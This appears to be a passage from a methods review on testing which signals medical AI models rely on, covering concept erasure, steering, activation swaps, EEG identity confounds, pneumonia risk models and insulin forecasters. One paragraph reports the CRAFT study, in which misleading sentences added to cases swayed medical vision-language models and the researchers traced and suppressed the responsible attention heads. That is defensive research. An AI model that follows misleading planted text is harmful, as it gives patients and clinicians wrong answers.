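Transplanting a lesion from one patient's slide to another's keeps every tile real, but a slide with tissue from two patients is still an unusual input, and the transplant may carry over differences in staining. The method also requires a finding with a specific location, which heart rate lacks. A tester could splice part of another patient's faster ECG into a recording, but this would transfer that patient's beat shapes along with the heart rate.

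## Changing the signal inside the model

Some signals can't be changed in the input without changing something else. For example, speeding up an ECG to raise the heart rate also narrows each beat, and no edit to an EEG can change the person's identity while keeping their brain activity the same. A representation intervention changes the signal inside the model instead. The tester runs the patient's data through the network up to a chosen layer, changes the values there, and lets the rest of the network continue from the changed values. This requires access to the model's internal state, which an outside auditor usually doesn't have for a commercial product. The tester also has to know which part of that state represents the signal, because changing the wrong part may alter something else.

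### Erasing, shifting and swapping

Extending the two-input model shows what the three main operations do. Suppose the network passes both standardised rates to its last layer, so its internal state is h = (H, R), and the output is still 2H. The correlation between the rates is still 0.8. This network encodes respiratory rate perfectly but doesn't rely on it, so a sound test should find no effect. The patient has H = 1 and R = 1, so the predicted log-odds are 2.

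Erasure removes whatever allows a linear probe to predict the signal. One method, iterative projection, repeats three steps:

1. Fit a linear probe for the signal, which gives a list of weights, w.
2. Remove the part of every patient's state that lies along w, by replacing h with h − (w·h / ‖w‖²)w.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and stop when it does no better than guessing.

In the example, the first probe for respiratory rate has weights (0, 1), and removing that direction leaves (H, 0). Heart rate still predicts respiratory rate, so the second probe has weights (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves (0, 0), so the model now gives every patient log-odds of 0.

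LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs only one step. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, describe it as the smallest adjustment of its kind after which no linear classifier can predict the signal. For a single signal s, it amounts to fitting the best linear probe and subtracting from each number in the state the part that goes along with the probe's prediction, ŝ:

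h′ = h − (ŝ − mean of s) × Cov(h, s) / Var(ŝ)

The best probe for respiratory rate in the example is R itself, so the new state is (H − 0.8R, 0).

The second operation, shifting or "steering", adds a multiple of a direction v to the state, so that h′ = h + αv. The tester might take v from a probe's weights, or from the difference between the average states of patients with high and low values of the signal. In the example, the probe's weights are (0, 1), but the average state changes by (0.8, 1) for each unit of respiratory rate, because patients who breathe faster also tend to have higher heart rates.

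In a swap, the tester runs the network on data from a second patient, the donor, saves the network's internal state, and copies part of it into the first patient's run. Copying the donor's whole state into the last layer would reproduce the donor's output, so the tester must copy only the part that is supposed to carry the signal.

The table shows each operation applied to respiratory rate for the patient with H = 1 and R = 1. The donor has H = −1 and R = −1.

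| Operation | New state | Log-odds (2 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | (0, 0) | 0 |
| LEACE | (0.2, 0) | 0.4 |
| Shift by −1 along the probe's weights | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Shift by −1 along the difference in averages | (0.2, 0) | 0.4 |
| Swap in the donor's second number | (1, −1) | 2 |

Three of the five operations show an effect of a signal that the network doesn't use, and all three also changed the heart rate.

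An ideal donor would differ from the patient only in the target signal. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *CRAFT*, using models that answer questions about medical images. To find the layers where a misleading sentence took effect, they added it to a case, then replaced the model's internal states with those saved from the same case without the sentence. Within those layers, they looked for attention heads (units that move information between parts of the input) whose removal undid the effect. Suppressing the selected heads, fewer than 1% of the total, reduced the share of cases in which the model followed the misleading text by up to 41 percentage points. No such pair exists for heart rate. The nearest equivalent is a time-warped copy of the patient's own ECG, but the model's internal state would also reflect the copy's narrower beats.

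Results also depend on which donors and which parts of the state the tester chooses. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that tests replacing 10% of the units support different claims from tests replacing 50%, so a report should state how the tester drew the swaps, along with the uncertainty of the result. By a formula that Asiaee uses, 738 randomly drawn swaps are enough to estimate the average of a score that ranges from 0 to 1 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. This holds only if the tester fixes the number of swaps in advance, rather than stopping when the result looks good.

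### Removing a signal and setting it to another value

Erasing heart rate from the example's state gives every patient log-odds of 0, and the AUROC falls to 0.5, so the network's performance clearly depends on heart rate. The fall doesn't show whether a faster heart raises or lowers the predicted risk, or what the output would be at 80 beats per minute. To find out, the tester has to set heart rate by shifting the state by a known amount or swapping in a known value, preferably using several values to get a dose-response curve.

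LEACE keeps the average state the same, so it moves each patient's state towards that average. For a yes-or-no signal such as atrial fibrillation, the average may lie between the two groups, where there are no real patients. The later layers then receive an unrealistic state, and their output may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in normal use.

Testers usually measure the effect of erasing a signal by how much accuracy the model loses, but this can miss the model's reliance on the signal. Suppose a network returns 2H + N, where H predicts the disease and N is background noise unrelated to it. Erasing N changes nearly every patient's output and, if anything, improves the AUROC. Comparing each patient's output before and after the erasure would show that the network relies on N.

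### Which features do EEG networks use?

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) applies probes and erasure to CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM, three networks pretrained on large collections of unlabelled recordings. A linear classifier on top of each network performs one of five tasks: detecting depression, stress or seizures, scoring sleep stages, or classifying seizure types. The signals tested are 63 hand-crafted EEG features, such as the power in a frequency band or the synchrony between electrodes. There are 945 combinations of network, task and feature.

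The researchers first fitted a ridge probe at each of the 12 layers. They counted a feature as encoded if it met four conditions on validation data:

- The best layer's R² was at least 0.04.
- It exceeded the R² for shuffled values and for random numbers by at least 0.01.
- It exceeded the second-best layer's R² by at least 0.002.
- If the feature had several components, no single one accounted for more than 90% of the total R².

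Of the 945 combinations, 847 (89.6%) passed. The R² threshold of 0.04 is low, although the typical frequency feature scored between 0.7 and 0.85. The third condition can exclude a feature that two layers encode equally well, so the 98 failures are not good evidence that the information is absent.

For each of the 847 combinations, the researchers erased the feature at its best layer, ran the rest of the network unchanged, and measured the fall in AUROC or F1-score on test data. They counted the feature as used if the confidence interval for the fall was above zero, the result remained significant after correction for testing 63 features, and the fall was larger than when they removed random directions. In 648 combinations (77%), the feature met all three criteria. In the other 199, a probe could detect the feature, but erasing it had no demonstrable effect on performance.

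The paper describes its eraser as only an approximation of LEACE. It removes the directions that vary with the feature but doesn't adjust for how the numbers in the state vary with one another. Like LEACE, it removes every linear trace of respiratory rate in the example above, but it moves the states further, and the patient's log-odds fall to 0.24 instead of 0.4. This extra change can make a feature look more important than it is. The paper presents its results as evidence about the approximation and doesn't claim LEACE's guarantees.

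There are other reasons to think 648 is too high. A random direction in a state of 200 numbers usually carries little of the variation between recordings, so removing it is a mild sham edit. The real fall only had to be larger than the random one, with no minimum difference. The researchers also ran the eraser on shuffled features but didn't require the real features to beat this stricter control. They calculated confidence intervals as if segments from the same person were independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

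Some of the largest effects look like general damage to the model. Editing any one of several very different features lowered LaBraM's F1-score on the seizure-type task by about 0.529, from 0.700 to 0.171. With three equally common classes, a classifier that gives every recording the same answer scores 0.167. The edits probably left the classifier unable to do the task at all, so these drops are weak evidence about any one feature.

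The researchers also trained a logistic regression on the features they had counted as used. On average, it recovered 79.3% of the networks' advantage over a classifier given random numbers, from about 99% for depression to 56% for stress. This shows that the features carry information about the diagnosis, but it doesn't confirm that the networks use them. For seizure detection with CSBrain, a classifier given only the power in five frequency bands reached an AUROC of 0.881, higher than the 0.817 for the features that had passed the erasure test.

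### When removing a signal improves predictions

An EEG is distinctive enough to identify a person, so a classifier may learn to recognise people instead of a condition. An earlier evaluation on a stress dataset used recordings from the same people for training and testing, and reported a balanced accuracy of up to 0.9047. When Lin and colleagues used different people for training and testing, they got 0.43 to 0.50 on the same dataset.

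They used LEACE to erase identity from the internal states of LaBraM, CBraMod and a third network, REVE. Before the erasure, a linear probe identified the person with a balanced accuracy of 70.5% to 99.5% in recordings of 36 people resting or doing mental arithmetic. Afterwards, its balanced accuracy was zero. They then trained new classifiers to distinguish the two conditions and tested them on people who were not in the training data. The table gives the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, for datasets with recordings of each person in both conditions. An established marker is an EEG difference between the conditions that earlier research found to recur across people.

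| Dataset | Established marker | LaBraM | CBraMod | REVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGMAT (mental arithmetic) | Yes | +12.0 | +6.0 | +7.4 |
| Test–retest | Yes | +4.2 | +4.4 | +13.9 |
| EEGMMIDB (imagined movement) | Yes | +17.5 | +8.3 | +26.7 |
| Audiovisual Shift | Yes | +24.2 | +21.6 | +14.4 |
| SleepDep (sleep deprivation) | No | +1.9 | +0.9 | +7.4 |
| SAM40 (stress) | No | −5.2 | −7.3 | +4.6 |
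| TDBRAIN | No | −7.9 | −18.4 | −0.4 |

Accuracy rose in all twelve cells with an established marker. Lin and colleagues report a probability of 0.00024 that this would happen by chance, but that calculation is valid only if the cells are independent, and the three networks share the same recordings. If each dataset is counted once instead, accuracy rose in all four, which would happen by chance with a probability of 1 in 16.

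Removing information can help. Suppose the state has two numbers. The first is a person's usual level of some brain rhythm, plus 10 while they do arithmetic. The second is the usual level alone. Anna's usual level is 60 and Ben's is 80.

| Recording | Original state | After erasing identity |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, resting | (60, 60) | (70, 70) |
| Anna, arithmetic | (70, 60) | (80, 70) |
| Ben, resting | (80, 80) | (70, 70) |
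| Ben, arithmetic | (90, 80) | (80, 70) |

No cut-off on the first number classifies all four original recordings correctly, because Ben's level at rest is higher than Anna's during arithmetic. After LEACE, everyone has the same average state, and a cut-off of 75 classifies all four correctly. A classifier could have done the same with the original states by subtracting the second number from the first. But with few people and hundreds of numbers, it may learn the differences between people instead, and erasure prevents this.

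Because Lin and colleagues trained new classifiers, the gains don't show that an existing classifier relied on identity. Giving everyone the same average also requires recordings from everyone, including the people in the test set. A clinic with a single recording of a new patient couldn't do this.

The method also can't be used to study a diagnosis that stays the same in all of a person's recordings. If Anna has Alzheimer's disease and Ben doesn't, erasing the difference between them also erases the diagnosis. Lin and colleagues therefore left this comparison out for Alzheimer's disease and recommend checking such classifiers against independent physiological evidence.

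They also edited the input to find out where the identity information came from. Removing the smooth background of the frequency spectrum lowered the probe's accuracy for identity by 9 to 19 points in LaBraM and CBraMod. Removing the peaks by the same procedure changed it by at most 0.8 points, so the procedure itself didn't cause the drop. In REVE, the probe's accuracy hardly changed in either case.

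Removal can also help when a network has learned a false cue. In *Mixed Signals*, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026) trained ECG networks on data in which an artefact, such as mains hum, appeared in 98% of recordings with a heart attack and 2% of the others. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, found the artefact and switched off its effect by editing the networks' weights. The artefact flipped 75% to 91% of the heart-attack predictions before the edit and 0% to 2% afterwards. On data where the artefact appeared at random, the AUROC for heart attacks rose from 0.67–0.69 to 0.84–0.86. Unlike a change to a network's internal state for one patient, the edit was permanent. But it involved no retraining, so the gain shows that the original networks had relied on the artefact.

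### Neurons that control an answer

*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that accept sound as well as text. The models received recordings or transcripts of people describing a picture of a kitchen scene and classified each speaker as cognitively healthy or impaired. For each model, the researchers compared how often each neuron was active in recordings that the model confidently and correctly classified as healthy with how often it was active in those correctly classified as impaired. They put the neurons with the largest differences in each direction into two sets, a "healthy" set that was more active for healthy speakers and an "impaired" set that was more active for impaired speakers. Each set held 0.5% of the neurons examined. The researchers then zeroed the neurons in one set at a time. As a control,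 they also zeroed 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.

Five of the eight models were accurate enough to test, and in three of them, some sets of selected neurons had a much larger effect than random sets. In Kimi-Audio, zeroing a "healthy" set flipped 88% of the correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", compared with 16% for random sets. Random neurons may be less active than the selected ones, so the researchers also compared the eight strongest sets with others matched for activity. Six of the eight still had a larger effect.

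Most of the change was the same for every recording, so the flip rate alone doesn't show that these neurons carry the model's evidence about the speaker. For the four strongest sets, adding a single constant to the log-odds accounted for 61% to 91% of the squared change, and the AUROC changed by no more than 0.059. Changing the neurons mainly made "impaired" more or less likely for everyone, much like moving a decision threshold, and left the ranking of speakers mostly intact. Sets found using speech alone also shifted the answers to written transcripts, so their effect wasn't specific to sound.

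Information about impairment was spread much more widely. New classifiers trained on the selected neurons had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97, but classifiers trained on random sets of neurons of the same size did about as well. The models' own answers had an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.84.

Zhao and colleagues also steered the model by adding the difference in average activity between the two groups. As they increased the strength, the answers moved steadily in the expected direction, but no further than when they added random vectors of the same size. A smooth dose-response curve is therefore weak evidence without a comparison to random vectors.

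The researchers decline to call the neurons biomarkers. They write that finding influential neurons doesn't prove that a model has learned medically valid signs of impairment, and that a recording's length, silences and speech rate explain part of the difference in activity they used to select the neurons. Their caution is justified because the experiment shows that the neurons affect the model's answer but doesn't connect them to any change in the speaker's brain.

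### Correlated signals and nonlinear traces

Erasing respiratory rate in the two-number example lowered the log-odds by 1.6, entirely through heart rate. Real EEG features are often as closely related, and many of the frequency features in the 63-feature study have correlations above 0.8. The researchers kept only one feature from each group of closely related features and found that the total effect of the frequency features hardly changed. This guards against counting one effect several times, but it doesn't identify which feature in a group the network uses.

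A tester can instead erase only the part of the signal that its correlates don't predict. In the example, this part is R − 0.8H. Erasing it with LEACE turns the state (H, R) into (H, 0.8H), and the log-odds correctly stay at 2. This method requires measurements of the correlated signal, and little is left to erase if the two signals are almost identical.

Linear erasure can also leave information behind. After Lin and colleagues erased identity from REVE's states in the sleep-deprivation dataset, a linear probe could no longer identify people, but a small neural network still did so with a balanced accuracy of 56.4%, compared with 2.8% for guessing. When a tester erases a signal in a middle layer, the later layers may still use what remains, so a null result would be inconclusive.

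If a state contains M², where M is the standardised heart rate, erasing M linearly leaves M² in place, because the two are uncorrelated. The tester can erase both together, then fit a nonlinear probe to check for other traces of heart rate. If the probe finds one, the tester can't yet rule out reliance, though the network may not use that trace.

### Compensation, idle pathways and flexible matching

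An edit to a network may have no effect even if the network relies on the signal, because another part of the network can make up for the change, much as one column in a patient's record can substitute for another. If a tester zeroes one attention head, the other heads in that layer can't respond, because they run side by side with it. Heads in later layers can respond, because they take the changed sum of the heads' outputs as their input. Zhu and colleagues write that a tester can zero one head without the others compensating, because the heads' outputs add up, but this is true only of heads in the same layer.

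To detect compensation, a tester can also erase the signal in all the later layers and use probes to check whether it reappears. The tester can also hold the other units at the values they had before the edit. If the output changes only when those units are held fixed, they had been compensating.

An edit can also create an effect through a pathway that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, u and v. The first equals the heart rate, H, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second adds 4v to the output, but v is 0 for every real patient. The network therefore doesn't rely on heart rate through either number.

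Now suppose a tester replaces the component along the diagonal direction, (1, 1), in a patient with the state (1, 0) with that of a donor with the state (−1, 0). The patient's state becomes (0, −1), and the output falls by 4. The diagonal appears to carry heart rate because it includes u, and changing it affects the output because this also changes v. But v never changes with heart rate in real patients.

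Swapping both numbers exposes the error, because the state becomes (−1, 0) and the output doesn't change. If swapping a small part of the state has an effect but swapping a larger part that contains it doesn't, a tester should be suspicious of that effect. This pattern doesn't prove that the pathway is idle, because two real effects can cancel out in the larger swap, so the tester should also check whether the edited state resembles any real one. Here it doesn't, since v is never −1 in a real patient.

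Some methods search for the part of the internal state to swap by learning a translation between that state and a hypothesis about how the network works, such as "the output rises with heart rate". Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be any function, it can make almost any network fit almost any hypothesis. A flexible enough translation can act as a lookup table that lists, for each patient and donor, an internal state that produces the output the hypothesis predicts, even if the network doesn't perform the calculation the hypothesis describes.

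As with overly flexible probes, the tester can restrict the translation to linear functions, fit it on some patients, and test it on other patients and on heart rates that weren't in the fitting data. The tester should also fit the same kind of translation to a network with random weights, and to the real network with shuffled heart rates. If the swaps appear to work in either case, the method can't show that the network relies on heart rate.

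## The model's response and the body's response

All the tests described so far change something in a computer, such as a number in a record or a direction in a network's internal state, and measure the effect on the model's output. They don't change anything in the patient, so if lowering the heart rate in a record lowers the predicted risk, that is not evidence that slowing the patient's heart would lower the real risk.

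Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a model that responds to a change in heart rate differently from the body. They trained it on the records of pneumonia patients to predict who would die. For 91% of the patients, the recorded heart rate was 0, a code meaning that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. The model added to the predicted risk for rates between 125 and 200. Changing a patient's recorded rate from 150 to 0 would therefore lower the predicted risk, even though an actual heart rate of 0 means cardiac arrest.

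A test of reliance measures a change in the model's output. The effect on patients of changing a signal S from s to s′ is

E(Y | do(S = s′)) − E(Y | do(S = s))

where Y is what happens to the patient. Calculating this effect requires an experiment on patients or assumptions about what causes what. Total reliance also requires assumptions about the body, but it is still a change in the model's output.

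### Identical records, different effects

Fujita and Hattori (2026), in *When AI Generates Covariates*, prove that the part a marker plays in the records does not determine what would happen if someone changed it. Their proof describes two worlds that produce the same records. In the following version, the marker is a fast heart rate and the outcome is the number of days in hospital. Half of the patients have fast hearts, and doctors decide by coin toss who gets a certain treatment. The average stays are the same in both worlds:

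| Heart rate | Days without treatment | Days with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 3 |
| Fast | 10 | 7 |

In the first world, the fast heart rate itself prolongs the stay. A drug that slowed the heart to normal would shorten the stay by six days for an untreated patient and by four for a treated one. In the second world, an unrecorded infection prolongs the stay. Every infected patient has a fast heart rate, and no one else does. Slowing the heart leaves the infection in place, so the stay doesn't change.

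A prediction model would learn the same table in either world. Changing "fast" to "normal" for an untreated patient would lower its prediction from 10 days to 4 in both worlds, and no probe, attribution score or intervention on the model could show which world the records came from. Randomising the treatment doesn't help, because that doesn't randomise heart rate. To tell the worlds apart, researchers would have to slow patients' hearts and observe the outcome, as the landiolol trials did.

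Fujita and Hattori mainly discuss markers that AI systems generate from notes, conversations and wearable devices. They write that if a cue seems to work better when a generated fatigue marker is high, this doesn't imply that changing the marker would improve outcomes. They treat the possibility that it would as a hypothesis for the next trial.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Caruana and colleagues recount the best-known example of this confusion. A project in the mid-1990s set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method that produced readable rules revealed the pattern Richens described, in which patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Hospitals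 had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and without hospital care their risk would have been much higher.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned that asthma lowered the risk, and chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing a single weight. They could also have corrected the networks for asthma, for example by retraining them without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because these might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have advised against admitting them.

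Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, so a clinician can inspect every curve. They used data on 14,199 patients from the original project. The model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The model learned the asthma pattern again and also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also receive earlier and more aggressive care.

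A test of reliance would correctly find that this model relies on asthma, since changing asthma from "yes" to "no" raises the predicted risk. Whether that is a fault depends on what the model is for. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) describes it as a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally get. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know the risk without that care, and the low predicted risk for patients with asthma holds only if they receive it.

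Caruana and colleagues propose deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Either repair is simple to carry out, but deleting the curve leaves related inputs, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, which may carry part of the same pattern. Redrawing it requires someone to decide how much asthma should raise the risk, and the records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. The repaired model may also look less accurate, because patients in the test set received the same care as those in the training set, and learning these patterns improves accuracy on the test set, according to the slides.

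### Predicting the outcome of a stated treatment

The doctor in this example needs two predictions for the same patient, one for admission and one for treatment at home:

E(Y | X = x, do(T = hospital)) and E(Y | X = x, do(T = home))

Statisticians call this prediction under intervention. An ordinary model estimates E(Y | X = x), the average outcome of similar patients under whatever care they received. In *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) warn against interpreting such a model's parameters or predictions causally, though they consider it perfectly acceptable for many uses.

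Adding the treatment to the model's inputs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose mild and severe cases are equally common, and a summary of the record doesn't distinguish them. Treatment halves the risk of death in both, from 10% to 5% in mild cases and from 50% to 25% in severe ones. If doctors treat patients at random, 15% of treated patients and 30% of untreated patients die. If they treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, 21% of treated patients and 18% of untreated patients die. A model given only the summary and the treatment would then predict a higher risk with treatment than without it. This prediction would be accurate for the patients in the records but wrong about the effect of treatment.

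Fujita and Hattori prove a general version of this. Whenever a summary omits something that affects the outcome, one way of assigning treatment causes no error in the estimated treatment effect and another does, even though the summary predicts how patients would fare under the treatment equally well in both cases. They conclude that no measure of predictive accuracy can show that such a summary is safe to use for estimating treatment effects.

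*From algorithms to action* (2022) criticises the common practice of using outcome models to guide treatment decisions on the grounds that they predict accurately. A trial that randomises groups of patients to care with or without a model directly tests whether the model helps. Where such a trial would be too costly, impractical or unethical, the paper recommends models that predict outcomes under intervention, because the effects of using them are foreseeable.

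These models have their own weaknesses. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) takes its estimates of treatment effects from other sources, so its predictions are only as good as those estimates. The effects must also be the same in the new patients as in the people originally studied, which the paper calls a strong assumption. Its models use each estimate as a single number, so the predictions don't reflect the uncertainty in the estimates. The intervention must also be well defined, because lowering blood pressure with a drug might have different effects from lowering it through diet. The models allow for patients who start treatments such as statins during follow-up, but it is less clear how to do this for treatments that are not simply on or off, such as insulin, whose dose can take any value and may change many times a day.

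### Why insulin seems to raise glucose

In type 1 diabetes the body makes too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so patients must take it. They try to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over time, while too much can lower it enough to cause confusion, seizures, coma or death. An insulin pump delivers a steady background flow, called basal insulin, and single larger doses, called boluses, to cover meals or correct high glucose.

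Glucose forecasting software uses past glucose readings, insulin doses and meals to predict glucose over the next half hour or more. It is a useful case because the patient can change one of its inputs, the dose. A person who enters a planned dose will naturally take the forecast as a prediction of what that dose would do.

The records make this effect hard to learn. Patients usually take a bolus when they eat, and the dose is roughly proportional to the carbohydrate in the meal. Suppose that an hour after a meal, each gram of carbohydrate has raised glucose by 2 mg/dL and each unit of insulin has lowered it by 10, and that the patient always takes one unit per 10 grams. A meal of 60 grams with 6 units then raises glucose by 120 − 60 = 60 mg/dL. The table compares the true rule with two others that fit every meal just as well:

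| Rule | Effect of 1 gram | Effect of 1 unit | 60 grams with 6 units | 3 units without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | +2 | −10 | +60 | −30 |
| Insulin does nothing | +1 | 0 | +60 | 0 |
| Insulin raises glucose | 0 | +10 | +60 | +30 |

Only an unusual event, such as a dose without food or a meal without the usual dose, can separate the three rules. Missing records make the problem worse, because if the patient doesn't log meals, the carbohydrate column contains only zeros and only the third rule still fits. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* reports that one participant in the OhioT1DM dataset logged 31 of at least 141 expected meals.

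Automated pumps create the same false association in another way. They deliver more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so large doses tend to come shortly before high readings even without a meal.

### Two networks and one patient

*The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* compares two forecasting networks with the same structure and inputs: current glucose, insulin and carbohydrate. One network receives the inputs directly. In the other, fixed filters first convert each insulin dose into an estimate of the insulin still active in the body, which fades over six hours, and each meal into an estimate of the carbohydrate not yet absorbed. Because insulin and food act at different speeds, the filters separate their effects in time. The researchers trained both networks on six weeks of data from one woman and tested them on the last ten days of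 her data.

| | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Error at 30 minutes (root mean square, mg/dL) | 21.43 | 21.67 |
| Error at 60 minutes (root mean square, mg/dL) | 33.16 | 33.45 |
| SHAP scores for high insulin doses | mostly positive | mostly negative |
| Time in range after following the advice (30-minute forecasts) | 60.9% | 80.7% |

The network without filters was more accurate by a quarter of a milligram per deciliter, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked it. But its SHAP scores, which assign each input a share of the forecast, indicate that it had learned that insulin raises glucose, when insulin actually lowers it.

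Insulin and carbohydrate are so strongly correlated that these scores can have the wrong sign. With conditional filling, even the true rule in the earlier table would give insulin a positive score at any larger-than-average meal, because a large dose is a sign of a large meal. The paper's calculation for a linear model uses marginal filling, which gives the correct sign.

The researchers also tested the networks by using them to advise on doses. If glucose was above 180 two hours after a meal, their software ran the network with a range of possible doses and chose the dose i that minimised

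(forecast − 120)² + 10i²

The first term favours a forecast near 120 mg/dL, and the second penalises large doses. A simulator called ReplayBG estimated what would have happened to the patient. It fits a physiological model to eight hours of the patient's data, then reruns those hours with the extra insulin.

The network without filters never recommended any insulin, so the median time in range stayed at 60.9%. The other network recommended a median of one bolus and raised the time in range to 80.7%, or 79.2% with 60-minute forecasts. The median time below 70 stayed at zero.

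The software changes only the dose and reruns the network, so its failure to recommend insulin with the first network is evidence about that network's reliance on insulin. If the forecast without extra insulin was 200 mg/dL, the software would have recommended one unit if the network had predicted that it would lower glucose by even 0.1 mg/dL. The network evidently predicted almost no fall, or a rise. A network that wrongly predicts that insulin raises glucose could cause a worse mistake by leading software to recommend insulin for low glucose, but this software considered a dose only when glucose was above 180 mg/dL.

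The evidence is narrow because it comes from one woman, and only five of her meal periods met the study's criteria. The researchers chose her because she had logged her meals and insulin more thoroughly than the other 11 people in the dataset. They also warn that SHAP can't establish causes. If a patient often exercises after meals, for example, carbohydrate might get a low or even negative score because the exercise lowers glucose, and only someone who knows the physiology would recognise this as an error.

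### Paired insulin plans

Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, ran a larger test in the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts. They trained forecasters on simulated adults whose insulin came from a version of Control-IQ, a commercial automated pump controller. Then, for 20 simulated adults outside the training data, they created sets of episodes with the same person, history and future meals, changing only the insulin given from a certain moment on. Some insulin plans multiplied the basal rate by between 0 and 4, and others added a bolus of up to three times the person's average.

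For each pair of plans, the simulator gives the true difference in glucose and the forecaster gives a predicted one. The first two columns of the table show how often these differences have the same sign after four hours. Namazi and Shakeri also used each forecaster to select, from 14 bolus options, the one with the lowest predicted risk of high or low glucose. The last column shows how often this was the best option in the simulator. All figures are percentages.

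| Forecaster | Basal change, direction right | Bolus change, direction right | Best bolus chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX | 4.7 | 85.7 | 6.25 |
| GRU | 9.5 | 76.2 | 8.75 |
| iTransformer | 6.1 | 47.8 | 11.25 |
| PatchMLP | 5.9 | 76.4 | 30.00 |
| AttenGluco | 5.5 | 61.7 | 13.75 |
| Glimmer* | 5.6 | 73.4 | 31.25 |
| DLinear | no response | no response | 6.25 |

Six of the seven forecasters predicted the wrong direction for more than 90% of the basal changes. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so these models had clearly learned an incorrect relation. The error isn't peculiar to neural networks, because ARIMAX, a classical statistical model with few parameters, also made it.

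The training data suggest why. In the episodes that the controller managed, more insulin went with higher glucose afterwards, with a correlation of 0.45 for basal insulin and 0.46 for boluses. When Namazi and Shakeri changed the insulin themselves, the correlations were −0.93 and −0.90. The false association was much steeper for basal insulin. Glucose rose by 65.5 mg/dL per unit of basal insulin in the original episodes, but fell by 11.5 when the researchers changed the dose. For boluses, it rose by 7.5 and fell by 3.3. This may explain why the forecasters did worse on basal changes, although Namazi and Shakeri don't claim to have established a single cause.

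DLinear forecasts each series from that series' own past, so its predicted effect of insulin is always zero. It still had the smallest error of the seven forecasters in predicting the effect of basal changes, 52 mg/dL against 87 for the next best, because predicting no effect is closer to the truth than predicting a large effect in the wrong direction. Ranking the forecasters by this error alone would therefore put the only one that ignores insulin first.

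Getting the direction right wasn't enough to choose a good dose. ARIMAX had the best sign agreement for boluses but rarely chose the best option, and its choices had barely lower risk on average than the controller's original plan. The right dose also depends on how much each unit lowers glucose. If glucose is 100 mg/dL above target and each unit lowers it by 20, the right dose is 5 units. A model that predicts a fall of 10 per unit has the right sign but would recommend 10 units, enough to push glucose 100 below target.

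The comparison disadvantages the forecasters in one respect, because the simulator uses future meals to pick the best dose. That doesn't fully explain their poor choices, since giving every episode the same bolus option, chosen in hindsight, matched the best one in 47.5% of episodes, more than any forecaster did. The risk calculation may also favour large doses, because it stops after four hours and leaves out any later low from insulin that is still active. The forecasters' choices remained poor when Namazi and Shakeri excluded the largest changes.

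They also tested the forecasters as low-glucose alarms, using data from real patients in four clinical trials and aiming for two false alarms per patient per day. Averaged over eight forecasters and the four trials, the alarms gave at least 15 minutes' warning of 49.5% of the lows that began within half an hour of a bolus, and of 67.6% of the others. The wrong insulin effect can't fully explain this gap. In one of the trials, DLinear caught 31.5% of the lows after a bolus and 56.2% of the others, although it doesn't use insulin. A forecast that glucose will stay where it is also did worse after a bolus (27.3% against 45.2%). Lows that follow a bolus may be harder to predict from past glucose.

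### Extra doses in real records

Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, edited the records of 25 people with automated pumps. Wherever glucose was at least 180, they added a correction bolus of up to 2 units and the matching increase in active insulin to the input, then checked whether the forecast fell or stayed the same. The table gives the results for the largest dose, with each model's median error for 30-minute forecasts where basal records were available.

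| Model | Share of forecasts in the expected direction | Mean absolute error (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.01 | 17.52 |
| GRU | 0.11 | 15.81 |
| Transformer | 0.41 | 16.03 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.71 | 16.23 |
| PMB-NN | 0.85 | 16.24 |
| Physiological equation alone | 1.00 | 18.89 |

The most accurate model, the GRU, responded in the wrong direction almost nine times out of ten. PMB-NN is the same temporal convolutional network as in the row above, but its training also penalises disagreement with a simple equation,

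dG/dt = −k(G − G_b) − S × (active insulin) + c × (unabsorbed carbohydrate)

where G is glucose, G_b is the level it tends to return to, and S and c can't be negative. Insulin can therefore only lower glucose in the equation, although the network itself remains free to disagree. During training, fitting the data and agreeing with the equation pulled the network's weights in nearly opposite directions. This is what one would expect if the records contain a false association between insulin and high glucose, though Zhang and colleagues point out that the equation's simplifications could also contribute.

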